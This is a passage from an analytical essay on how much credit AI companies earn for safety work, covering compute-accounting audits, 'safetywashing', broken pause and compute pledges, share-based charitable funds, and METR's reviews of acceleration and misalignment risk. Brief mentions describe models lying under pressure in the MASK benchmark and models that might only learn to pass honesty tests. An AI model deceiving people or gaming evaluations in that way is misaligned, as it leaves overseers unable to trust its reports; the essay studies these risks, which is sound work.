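Finke thought the Google DeepMind figure was the best of the three guides to how researchers divide their time, because the company's index of its research is more complete. But Finke knew safety researchers there who reported more difficulty getting resources or permission to publish. The count would understate their work if permission was the problem, but a low count would be accurate if they lacked the resources to do more. Finke left out other companies, including Meta, xAI and every Chinese developer, partly because they lacked such convenient collections of their research. The computing figures from Anthropic and OpenAI don't fill that gap, because each covers only the company that published it.

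### Logging and auditing the chips

A common accounting method would remove some of these difficulties. In November, Dean and Larsen (2026) proposed one in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* to verify a slowdown in which companies would move computing away from capability work. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* had already proposed requirements on how companies allocate computing. Dean and Larsen concentrate on how to tell whether a company has complied.

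Under the proposal, each company would log all its computing in hours of chip use, under four headings: research and development, use of models by customers, use of models by the company's own staff and agents, and monitoring. Each entry would record the person or account that ran the job, the type of chip and the time. Research entries would also identify the code and datasets, the agent that started the job, and any other jobs it launched. Entries for model use would show which model ran, how much text it processed, and whether the results were used in training. They would include the transcript unless the company had promised not to retain it. Monitoring entries would identify the work being monitored.

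The company would then convert the hours on different chips into a single unit, such as the equivalent hours on Nvidia's H100, and use both AI and human reviewers to sort the jobs. Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with an example company:

| Use of computing | Share | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | Experiments on algorithms and data, training, and internal use of models for these purposes |
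| Serving customers | 19% | Answers to customers that do not feed into training |
| Customer use that feeds into training | 2% | Conversations that help improve later models |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | Monitors that look for misuse |
| Other research | 4% | Research with minimal effect on capabilities |
| Idle | 7% | Spare chips, downtime and new equipment not yet running |

Even if everyone agreed on every entry, the company could describe its safety effort in several ways. The "other research" is 4% of all its computing, but about 6% of its research computing (4/68). Including the safeguard classifiers raises the share of all computing to 8%. A published table lets readers calculate these figures themselves, which is much better than giving them a single percentage.

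Dean and Larsen count anything that improves capabilities at all as capability work, even if it also improves safety. They concede that the boundary is hard to define and has many edge cases. For their purpose, it only needs to stop companies from making large capability gains under another label. The rule suits verifying a slowdown, but it makes the table an imperfect record of safety work. The 64% includes safety research that also improves capabilities, and the 4% may include research that has little to do with either safety or capabilities.

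A company would have a motive to mislabel work if a regulator limited its capability research. It could describe a project to make agents more reliable as safety work, for instance, without mentioning that reliable agents also speed up its research. Dean and Larsen worry particularly about this misclassification and about the use of outside computing. They point out that both can happen without deception, because people who must meet a target tend to interpret doubtful cases in their own favour. They also list lying executives and conspiracies that a company's leaders know nothing about.

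The proposed remedy begins with regular disclosure, perhaps every two weeks. The company would publish its allocation, its methods, its estimated error rate and any discrepancies its auditor could not resolve. It would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects not classified as capability research, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If a tenth of the computing in those projects were really capability work, 30 independent draws would have a 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%, chance of including at least one mislabelled project. If only a fiftieth were mislabelled, the chance would be about 45%. Readers would therefore have a good chance of spotting large abuses if the descriptions were candid enough, but they couldn't detect work that was never logged.

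Dean and Larsen propose that a third party audit the disclosure. Companies would first include it in the safety frameworks they publish under California's SB 53, and later in financial filings or other reports where a false statement carries real liability. They expect executives and directors who could face penalties to check the numbers more carefully themselves.

They consider their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown when companies have strong reasons to cheat. They argue that additional auditing could keep the error at about 6% even then. This figure is unrelated to Anthropic's 6%. If it means six percentage points of total computing, it is accurate enough for their purpose, since their example company would cut capability research from 66% of its computing to 20%. But an error that size would be far too large for judging safety research that takes 4% of computing. An auditor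 could confirm that such a company had slowed down and still be unable to tell whether its safety research had doubled or stopped.

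## Deciding which safety work and pledges earn credit

Even a perfect audit of a company's safety spending wouldn't show how much credit it deserves. The company might have done the same work just to please its customers, or the work might have made its models more capable as well as safer. It might have announced the spending and never delivered it. If it promised a gift, its size might depend on how fast the dangerous part of the business grows. Each of these doubts suggests a test that a claim to credit can pass, partly pass or fail.

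The tests apply to offset and character claims but matter less for mitigation claims. If a law forces a company to install a safeguard, its models are still safer, but the company can't also claim the safeguard as a good deed.

### Whether the company would have done it anyway

Buyers of carbon offsets use the term "additionality" for the condition that a payment must produce a benefit that would not have happened anyway. Paying a landowner to spare a forest does nothing for the climate if nobody was going to cut it down. Safety work raises the same doubt because it is often good business. Customers want models that follow instructions and keep information confidential, regulators demand documents and tests, and many talented researchers prefer to work for a company that takes the dangers seriously.

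Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), which announced a charitable fund, lists some of the mission-driven work the company does itself: research on safety and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), applied biomedical research, and discounts for nonprofits and scientific institutions. Anthropic says it keeps this work inside the company because the work has "both a public benefit component and for-profit value".

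The admission doesn't show that Anthropic would have done all of this research for profit. A bank will pay for a chatbot that makes fewer mistakes, but it has little reason to pay for research on whether a model several generations away might deceive its developers. A company earns credit for safety work beyond what profit alone would have justified, and outsiders can only estimate how much that is. Suppose a company employs 100 safety researchers but would employ 40 if it cared only about profit. Suppose 30 of the other 60 would otherwise have done safety research at universities, where they would have achieved half as much for lack of computing power. Hiring them took away university research equal to the work of 15 company researchers, so the company's net contribution is the work of 45.

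A safety pledge can stop earning a company credit once the law requires it. When Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, no law required one. California's SB 53 now obliges large developers to publish such frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which has outside experts grade nine AI companies, notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. The timing suggests that legal pressure explains at least part of the improvement. The institute was more direct about the Chinese developer Z.ai, attributing its rating largely to Chinese regulation rather than to leadership by the company.

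Additionality is easiest to believe when a company acts against the wishes of a paying customer. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract after refusing to allow unrestricted use of its model, because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The refusal may have pleased staff and other customers, so a commercial motive is possible, but it is a much less natural explanation here than for a safety feature that customers requested. The refusal is also only part of Anthropic's military record, and the institute's reviewers criticized the company for "questionable military engagements".

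In Amodei's race to the top, Anthropic might make safety so attractive to customers that every company had to provide it. Profit would then explain all of the resulting work, so under this test nobody would earn credit for continuing it. That seems right, provided the credit goes to whoever created the demand. Persuading customers to insist on safety tests before they buy is useful work, and rivals who only respond to those customers haven't done it.

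### Whether the work also makes AI more capable

A company's work can add to the danger by making AI more powerful, even if its reasons were entirely public-spirited. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the standard example. People compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed the method in 2017, partly to give AI systems goals too subtle to write down. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times its size without this training. Later that year it used the method to build ChatGPT, whose success intensified the commercial race.

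In their 2024 paper *Safetywashing*, Richard Ren and colleagues proposed a way to detect such overlap. They collected dozens of language models' scores on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that accounted for the most variation between models. This combination accounted for about three quarters of the variation, so they treated it as a measure of general capability. They then ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean an identical order, and 0 would mean no relation.

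Scores on several well-known safety benchmarks closely tracked models' general capabilities. The correlation was about 0.8 for both ETHICS, a test of moral judgment, and TruthfulQA, which checks whether models repeat popular misconceptions. For calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, the correlation depended on the formula. It was above 0.9 for the Brier score, which also rewards correct answers, but about 0.2 for a measure of calibration error alone. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, the correlation was close to −0.9, because more capable models knew more and were therefore less safe.

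A company could therefore train a bigger model and report its higher ETHICS score as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues called this safetywashing. They proposed defining AI safety as a set of goals that experiments can separate from general progress in capabilities.

Correlations between safety scores and capability scores are better evidence about additionality than about acceleration. If a safety score rises whenever models get bigger, much of the improvement would have come without any safety research, but working on the score doesn't necessarily speed up capabilities. A low correlation also doesn't prove that the work is harmless. A filter that blocks requests for weapon recipes doesn't change a model's capability score, but it may give the developer the confidence to release the model. An improvement can also be real even if it came from greater capability, since a model that repeats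 fewer medical myths harms fewer patients.

MASK, a 2025 benchmark by Ren and a larger group that included some of the same researchers, supports the basic distinction. The researchers measured honesty separately from accuracy. They asked a model neutrally what it believed, then pressured it to say something else, and counted a lie only when the two answers conflicted. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest, so a company can't expect its next upgrade to improve honesty automatically. Anthropic's 6% figure and Dean and Larsen's accounting method use a stricter rule for research computing, under which work doesn't count as safety if it also advances capabilities.

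A strict separation risks excluding some of the most useful work. Companies are unlikely to adopt a safety method that makes their products much worse, and customers may leave those that do, so the methods that protect people in practice will often also improve the product. In January 2023, Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of reinforcement learning from human feedback, defended the technique, arguing that researchers needed to get simple methods working before they could make progress on harder problems, and that it had done little to bring dangerous AI closer.

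Safety researchers need not avoid methods that also make models more useful. A company that makes models both safer and more useful has probably done more good than one that invents a perfectly safe system nobody wants. But the first company already earns revenue from the usefulness, so it can claim credit only for the gain in safety minus any danger the extra capability brings, and it should try to estimate both. Publishing the method strengthens its case because rivals' models then become safer too, though they also become more capable.

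### Whether the company delivered

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by co-founder and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike. The team's goal was to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI pledged the team, over those four years, 20% of the computing power the company had secured by the date of the announcement.

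The pledge's wording allowed for very different amounts of computing. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units by July 2023 and spread the promised 20% evenly over four years, at 5 units a year. If its total computing then tripled every year, the team's share would be 5% in the first year, 1.7% in the second, 0.6% in the third and 0.2% in the fourth. OpenAI could have kept its word and still given the team a tiny share of its computing by the end, though many people who heard "20%" probably imagined much more.

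In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had taken second place to products and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. A few days later Jeremy Kahn reported in *Fortune* that the team had never received close to 20%. People familiar with its work told him that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips.

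The team did produce research, including a study of whether a weak model could supervise a stronger one, and OpenAI offered $10 million in grants to outside researchers. The research and grants earn credit, but the computing that OpenAI promised and didn't deliver does not, even though the promise brought the company ten months of goodwill. If OpenAI had pledged a stated number of chip-hours each quarter and publicly reported how many the team used, people would have been much more likely to notice a shortfall.

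Anthropic's promise to pause lasted longer, and the company withdrew it in stages. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to stopping the training of more powerful models if it couldn't put the necessary safeguards in place in time. It made an exception for extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception, saying it might lower its safeguards if another developer crossed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk. Vincent made much the same excuse about other buyers. On 24 February 2026, in version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. It now separates the steps it will take regardless of what others do from those it recommends to the whole industry.

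Anthropic gave several reasons for replacing its old commitment. Tests of dangerous capabilities were too imprecise to show clearly when a model crossed a threshold, and governments had been slow to act. A company acting alone probably couldn't provide the strongest safeguards, such as security against theft by a hostile state. If careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that it wouldn't help anyone for the company to stop training models. Anthropic instead promised public safety goals, regular risk reports and outside review of some of them. It also said it would delay development if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

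These may be good reasons for changing the policy, but Anthropic still loses the credit for its promise. It knew in 2023 that its rivals might not stop. A promise to stop anyway was worth something because it would bind the company when stopping was expensive. For more than two years, Anthropic could cite the promise to recruits and legislators, some of whom may have relied on it.

Anthropic still deserves credit for its actions under the old policy. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against weapons-related misuse because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the relevant threshold. It also rewrote the policy in public, which is better than leaving a promise in place and ignoring it.

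A company's promise to stop only if others do earns little credit until someone arranges for them to stop together. In its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own if they approached a danger threshold. Some had made the pledge depend on what competitors did. Reviewers wrote that the changes had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the institute urged Anthropic to reverse its February decision. It made a similar complaint about the companies' newer calls for a slowdown, which would take effect only if many companies in several countries stopped together on verifiable terms.

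For the index, seven experts graded the companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June. Scores run from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+.

| Company | Overall grade | Score | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C− | F |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | D− | F |
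| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | D− | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

Anthropic's safety policy received a B−, the highest grade for safety frameworks, even though the company had just removed the pause from it. The grade is compatible with the criticism of that change because the panel graded companies on their practices as a whole, and what remained of Anthropic's policy was still more detailed than most of its rivals' policies. But readers can't tell from the grades how well each company keeps its promises, or which work was voluntary and which the law required.

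Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers on its panel share its concerns. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer the institute's survey, which may partly explain their low grades. Mistral told Axios that the approach penalizes openly released models, whose users can add their own safety controls. None of this casts much doubt on the finding about pauses, which anyone can check by comparing old and new versions of the policies.

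A company can also do better than it promised. OpenAI halted reinforcement learning for two weeks in August, a month after the index appeared. A company that pauses earns credit even if it had withdrawn its promise to pause.

### Whether the gift depends on the risky activity

A gift depends on the risky activity if the company would have less to give after slowing down. One example is the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, announced on 18 October 2026, to which Anthropic contributed 846,840,960 of its own shares, or 5% of the total at the end of June, counting options and similar rights. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026) quotes the rule in Anthropic's share prospectus for adding more. The board may issue up to another 2% each time the share price rises 50% above the previous milestone, starting from the initial public offering price. To reach a milestone, the shares must close above it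 on at least 90 of the last 120 trading days and have a ten-day average above it. The first increase therefore can't come before spring 2027.

The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic owns outright. Anthropic says it chose this form over a conventional charity to allow different kinds of giving, such as large donations to nonprofits or direct payments to particular groups, including workers whose jobs AI disrupts. It has ruled out using the shares for lobbying or political donations. Anthropic's board decides what to pay out until it approves a governance structure for the fund. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose most of the directors, four of the seven according to Zinner (2026) in *Anthropic After the IPO*, which offers some protection. But on the test of delivery, Anthropic has only set the money aside, because the shares have not yet left its control.

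Anthropic sold its shares to the public at $83 each, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). At that price the fund's holding was worth about $70 billion, and its stake could grow. If the company had 100 shares, with 5 in the fund, the board would issue 2 more to the fund at the first milestone, bringing it to 7 out of 102, or 6.9%. At the second it would issue 2% of 102, bringing the fund to 9.04 out of 104.04, or 8.7%. The table continues the calculation for one more milestone. It assumes that the board always adds the full 2%, that the fund gives nothing away, and that the company issues no shares for other purposes.

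| Share price | Fund's share of the company | Fund's value | Value if the board adds no shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| $83.00 | 5.0% | $70 billion | $70 billion |
| $124.50 | 6.9% | $148 billion | $105 billion |
| $186.75 | 8.7% | $286 billion | $158 billion |
| $280.13 | 10.5% | $528 billion | $237 billion |

By the third milestone, the share price is 3.4 times its original level and the fund is worth 7.5 times its original value. Other shareholders pay for the difference, because each new issue reduces their share of the company by about 2%. If the share price halved instead, the fund would lose $35 billion and the board would have no milestone to reward.

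The arrangement gives the board a charitable reason to favour growth. Suppose the directors are considering whether to hold back a dangerous model, and expect the delay to cut the share price by a tenth. The fund would then lose about $7 billion, in addition to investors' losses. A director who would never endanger the public for profit might still hesitate to take that money from laid-off workers.

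The fund makes up only about a quarter of the giving that Anthropic advertises. The company says roughly 20% of its shares will go to the public good, a figure that includes the seven founders' pledges to donate 80% of their holdings and a programme that matches shares pledged by employees. About half the staff take part, and Token Runner found that the programme cost $541 million in 2025. The founders made their pledges when they started the company, so only the fund's 5% of shares was new in October.

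The value of the founders' pledges also depends on growth. In January, Fortune (2026) cited an estimate that each founder had about $3.7 billion, so 80% of the seven fortunes came to about $21 billion. The estimate did not reflect investment talks that valued Anthropic at $350 billion, and the public offering valued the company at more than four times that. The pledges must now be worth far more, though no founder has promised a larger share. The pledges weaken one selfish motive, because a founder who keeps only a fifth of a fortune gains less from enlarging it, but a founder who sincerely wants to give the rest away has an unselfish reason to enlarge it.

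OpenAI's arrangement is older and larger. When the company restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit parent became the OpenAI Foundation, with a 26% stake in the business. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Bret Taylor (2025), who chairs the boards of both the company and the Foundation, valued the stake at about $130 billion and said that the Foundation would receive more shares if the company reached a valuation milestone. He also announced a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", which includes reducing AI's risks. Fortune (2026) noted that the commitment had no time frame.

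The Foundation's spending has been small relative to its $130 billion stake. In 2025 it awarded $40.5 million to 208 American nonprofits, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025). That is about 0.03% of the stake. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, Taylor (2026) promised at least $1 billion over the following year for life sciences, jobs, AI resilience and community programmes. At that pace, the Foundation would need 25 years to spend the $25 billion, even if all of the money counted towards it. The safety of AI models will receive only part of the money, because it is one of three priorities within the resilience programme, alongside biosecurity and the effects of AI on children.

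For now, the Foundation should get credit for its grants and not for its valuation, though it has fair excuses for a slow start. The Chronicle of Philanthropy explained that much of the Foundation's wealth exists on paper and isn't cash it can hand out. In March the Foundation was still looking for an executive director, and a new foundation that tried to spend $10 billion in its first year would probably waste a good deal of it.

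The Foundation also controls the business, so the board that can slow OpenAI down is responsible for a charity whose wealth would shrink if OpenAI slowed. Orson Aguilar, who leads a coalition of the Foundation's critics, asked the Chronicle of Philanthropy whether it was a true foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". Closing a profitable product for safety reasons, despite the loss to its endowment, would be better evidence that it is a true foundation than more grants would be.

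Both companies defend the link between growth and giving as the purpose of the arrangement. Taylor wrote that the more OpenAI succeeds, the more the nonprofit will have for its philanthropy. Anthropic makes the same point about its fund, and compares the extra shares with the escalating awards that technology companies commonly give their executives. If the shares would otherwise have rewarded executives for raising the share price, giving them to the public is plainly better, and the executives lose a personal reason to hurry. But the fund gives Anthropic more reason to hurry than a fixed gift, or shares in companies that don't build AI, would have.

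How much the dependence matters also varies with the harm. If AI puts millions of people out of work while making its developers immensely rich, a fund of Anthropic shares will be largest when those people most need it, and worth far more than a fixed gift. If one of Anthropic's own models causes a catastrophe, the shares will probably collapse, leaving the fund with the least to give when its help is most needed. The fund is therefore a sensible way to provide for job losses but a poor way to provide for disasters, even setting aside whether charity could ever cancel such a risk.

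DeVaan, a critic who has studied the donations of the very rich, told Fortune (2026) that AI companies can't be responsible for defining their own altruistic mandate and that the public has to do it. Anthropic could answer much of this objection by handing the fund's shares to trustees whom its board can't replace. The prospectus allows the fund to sell or transfer its shares, so those trustees could also exchange some of them for assets that would keep their value if Anthropic slowed down.

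## Calculating whether the safety work removes as much risk as the company adds

A company's safety work can pass every test for credit and still remove much less risk than its capability work adds. Let *a* be the probability of catastrophe that the capability work adds, and *m* the probability that the safety work removes. The company's net added risk is *a* − *m*. If this is positive, the company has made catastrophe more likely despite its safety work. If it is zero, the company has left the risk unchanged, which may not satisfy people who never agreed to the experiment.

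Suppose a hypothetical company's capability work adds 4 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe over ten years and its safety work removes 1.5, for a net increase of 2.5. The company then doubles its safety work, so *m* rises to 3, while its capability work grows by half, so *a* rises to 6 and the net increase becomes 3. The company can truthfully report that it doubled its safety work and that safety's share of its research grew, even though it has become more dangerous.

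Nobody can observe *a* or *m*. Insurers can estimate the risk of fire from records of past fires, but there is no such record of AI catastrophes. The calculation still limits what a company can plausibly claim. Suppose that nobody would take the company's place if it closed, and that its safety work affects only its own systems. Then *m* can't exceed *a*, because even perfect safeguards remove only the risk that those systems create. To make the world safer on balance, the company would have to reduce risk from other sources, such as its rivals' models.

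### The break-even ratio

Anthropic estimated, by a deliberately narrow count, that safety took 6% of its research computing. This gives a rough idea of how productive safety work has to be to offset the risk the company adds. Suppose the other 94% adds risk, with each unit adding the same amount, *r*, and each unit of safety computing removes *k* times as much. The safety work breaks even when 6*kr* = 94*r*, so *k* = 94/6, or about 15.7. Each hour of chip time spent on safety would then have to remove as much risk as about 15.7 hours of other research add.

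That is a demanding ratio, though not an absurd one. Training a frontier model takes an enormous amount of computing, while a safety experiment may need little, and a method that works can protect every later model. The ratio also depends heavily on how the company classifies its work:

| Assumption | Computing that removes risk | Computing that adds risk | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow count of safety, and everything else adds risk | 6% | 94% | 15.7 |
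| Narrow count, but half of everything else is harmless | 6% | 47% | 7.8 |
| Another 4% serves both purposes and counts as safety | 10% | 90% | 9.0 |
| Another 30% serves both purposes and counts as safety | 36% | 64% | 1.8 |

Only the 6% figure comes from Anthropic. The last row makes the company look better than it should, because work that serves both purposes adds some risk as well as removing some.

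The assumption behind 15.7 is probably too harsh overall. Some of the 94% must be harmless, the 6% leaves out the classifiers that screen for misuse, and computing is a poor measure of work that people do mostly by thinking. The calculation also counts capability work that the company's rivals would have done anyway. In other ways it is too lenient. It leaves out the computing that serves customers, some of whom may misuse the models. It also treats every unit of capability research as equally dangerous, when the last step to a system that people can't control may add more risk than all the earlier ones. A company whose safety work removed as much risk as it added last year could therefore fall far short this year with the same 6%.

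### Choosing what to compare the company with

Both *a* and *m* measure a difference between the actual world and an alternative, so their values depend on which alternative is used. The next table uses invented numbers, in percentage points of catastrophe risk, for one company that behaves the same way in every row.

| Alternative | *a* | *m* | Net added risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No such company, and nobody in its place | 6 | 3 | +3 |
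| The same company, moving more slowly | 3 | 1 | +2 |
| A less careful rival in its place | 0 | 2 | −2 |

If nobody would replace the company, all its capability work and all its safety work count. If the company is compared with a slower version of itself, the only work that counts is the capability work and safety work it could do only by hurrying, such as safety experiments on more advanced models. If a less careful rival would replace the company, the rival would do the same capability work, so *a* falls to zero, and a third of the safety work, so *m* is 2.

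The last row combines Vincent's defence, that somebody else would buy if he refused, with a claim to be better than that other buyer. It assumes that a rival would otherwise have done all of the company's capability work. If the rival would have done only two thirds of it, *a* would be 2 and the net would be zero. If the rival would have done less than that, the company would add risk even though it is more careful than the rival.

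The right alternative depends on who is deciding and what they can change. Anthropic's founders could have chosen not to start a company in 2021, so the top row mattered to them, as did their beliefs about who would fill the gap. A customer choosing between two suppliers has some reason to look at the bottom row. A board deciding when to train its next model can't undo the company's founding, but it can choose a slower pace, so the middle row is the relevant one. The less careful rival matters to that decision only to the extent that a slower pace would let the rival get ahead and do more harm as a result.

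### The race to the top

Amodei's case for being at the frontier relies mainly on a large *m*, which comes from rivals copying Anthropic's precautions. In his October reply to Nathan Calvin, which Mowshowitz reproduces in full, he wrote that he had learned repeatedly that setting an example is "hugely more effective" when the company doing it is at the frontier.

The argument is strongest when it starts from the rivals, who will build powerful AI whatever Anthropic does. Most of the risk is therefore outside Anthropic's control, and *a* is small. Rivals can dismiss a precaution as impractical until a leading company adopts it and keeps growing. Their own staff and customers can then ask why they don't do the same, and legislators can require it without being told that it would destroy the industry. A successful example therefore reduces the risk from every company that follows it. If rivals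 create 15 points of risk (another invented number) and copying cuts that by a fifth, it removes 3 points. Anthropic could then add up to 3 points, through its own models and any speeding up of the field, before it did net harm.

There is some evidence that other companies have copied Anthropic's safety measures. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Three months later OpenAI published a draft of a similar policy, its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind published its own in May 2024. That same month, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish such frameworks. Amodei says Anthropic played a key role in SB 53, the California law that now requires them, and argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. Anthropic also introduced extra protections for Claude Opus 4 two months before OpenAI took a comparable step with its ChatGPT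 agent.

This order of events fits the race to the top but doesn't prove it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had helped develop the idea of such policies and was recommending them to the whole industry. The British government also asked leading companies for their safety policies before its summit in November 2023. Some of the rivals' frameworks would probably have appeared without Anthropic, perhaps later and in weaker form. A framework also adds to *m* only if it changes what the company builds or releases.

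CA23 opposes Anthropic's strategy but credits the company with some of its competitors' improvements. CA23 also grants that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy, and that Anthropic's models are less misaligned in ordinary ways than OpenAI's. These concessions support the comparison with a less careful rival, and they come from someone with no wish to flatter the company.

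Rivals can also copy a company's weaker commitments. Six months after Anthropic widened the exception to its pause commitment in October 2024, OpenAI adopted a similar provision. By the Future of Life Institute's count, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided their pledges to pause. Each company had its own reasons for retreating, just as it had for publishing a framework. But if Anthropic takes credit when rivals copy its precautions, it should accept some of the blame when they copy its exceptions.

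### The case that Anthropic speeds the race

Calvin's list of what he saw as evidence against Anthropic included a team to design its own chips, deals for $500 billion of computing and heavy internal spending on accelerating AI research. Amodei replied that these were ordinary business and predated his call for a slowdown. That reasonably answers a charge of hypocrisy, but most of *a* comes from ordinary business.

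Amodei also wrote that Anthropic's costly, pro-safety decisions of the past year "far outweigh" Calvin's list. This comparison is a ledger whose two columns use different units. Amodei chose his entries because they cost Anthropic money and had safety benefits, but he did not estimate how much risk they removed. An expensive decision might remove much less risk than a cheap one.

CA23 infers a three-step strategy from Anthropic's conduct. Anthropic first races to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pauses and uses its lead over rivals to do alignment research. Finally, it completes the "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, and gambles on one decisive act to make the world secure. The first step increases *a* because racing pushes everyone forward, and the company expects much of its *m* to come from the pause. CA23 objects that Anthropic's lead will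 probably be less than a month. If so, the company accelerates AI for years in exchange for a few weeks of extra safety research.

The estimate of less than a month is a forecast based on the current state of competition, and a sudden advance at one company could make it wrong. But the objection doesn't depend on the exact figure, because rivals can shorten the lead without Anthropic's consent and Anthropic can't undo the acceleration it has already caused.

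Zarkesh explains from the inside how a safety-minded company could add more risk than it intended. By this account, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capability research at all, then decided to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to believe that pushing it forward was desirable. Anyone who thinks Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good has an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and that reason makes it easier to compromise on safety. Zarkesh was disturbed by how strong the case had to be before the company would risk falling behind.

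A company that does no capability research has an *a* close to zero. One that stays behind the leaders adds little, because it mostly repeats what others have already done. A company that sets the pace is responsible for part of the whole field's progress, so it needs a much larger *m* to offset the risk it adds. Anthropic's defence of being near the frontier therefore doesn't automatically justify leading it, even if the defence was right when the company first made it.

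Faisal (2026) reports in *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance* that Zarkesh wants Amodei and Sam Altman to talk directly, and wants their companies to build trust instead of communicating through essays and social media posts. If rivals can agree to slow down together, the less careful rival exists partly because the companies haven't talked, and a company that hasn't tried to talk can't treat that rival as a given.

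Zarkesh had hundreds of conversations over three months with people at other companies, in AI safety and in the media before publishing the letter. The letter is therefore more than a single employee's grievance, but it is still testimony. The size of *a* depends on how much sooner dangerous systems will arrive because of Anthropic, and neither Zarkesh nor CA23 measures that.

### METR on the speed of Anthropic's research

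The best outside evidence about speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

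METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate relies mainly on an index that combines scores on many tests. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because the index had understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to such tests than others do. METR wrote that it would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

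METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI itself. If progress is now twice as fast as before, AI would account for 0.8 of the extra 1.0, and the pace without it would be about 1.2 times the old one. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and that it found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

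Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If that is accurate, the redactions keep *a* down by withholding useful ideas from rivals, but they also leave the public to trust METR's judgment of evidence that METR itself found ambiguous.

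Even if research is twice as fast, *a* has not necessarily doubled. METR compared Anthropic with its own past, not with a world in which Anthropic didn't exist, and Anthropic's rivals also use AI to do research. The clearest danger from speed is that safety work may not keep up. If a dangerous level of capability arrives in 12 months instead of 24, a safety team working at its old pace will get half as much done before then, while a team that also worked twice as fast would get the same amount done. But as Lorica notes, much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Finding out whether a model is honest, or has only learned to pass tests of honesty, is not that kind of task. So there is some reason to expect AI to speed up capability research more than the safety research that matters most, though METR's figures don't establish it.

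### METR on why the risk was low

In October 2026 METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's risk report about misalignment, the possibility that models pursue goals their developers didn't intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July. But it based that view mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk.

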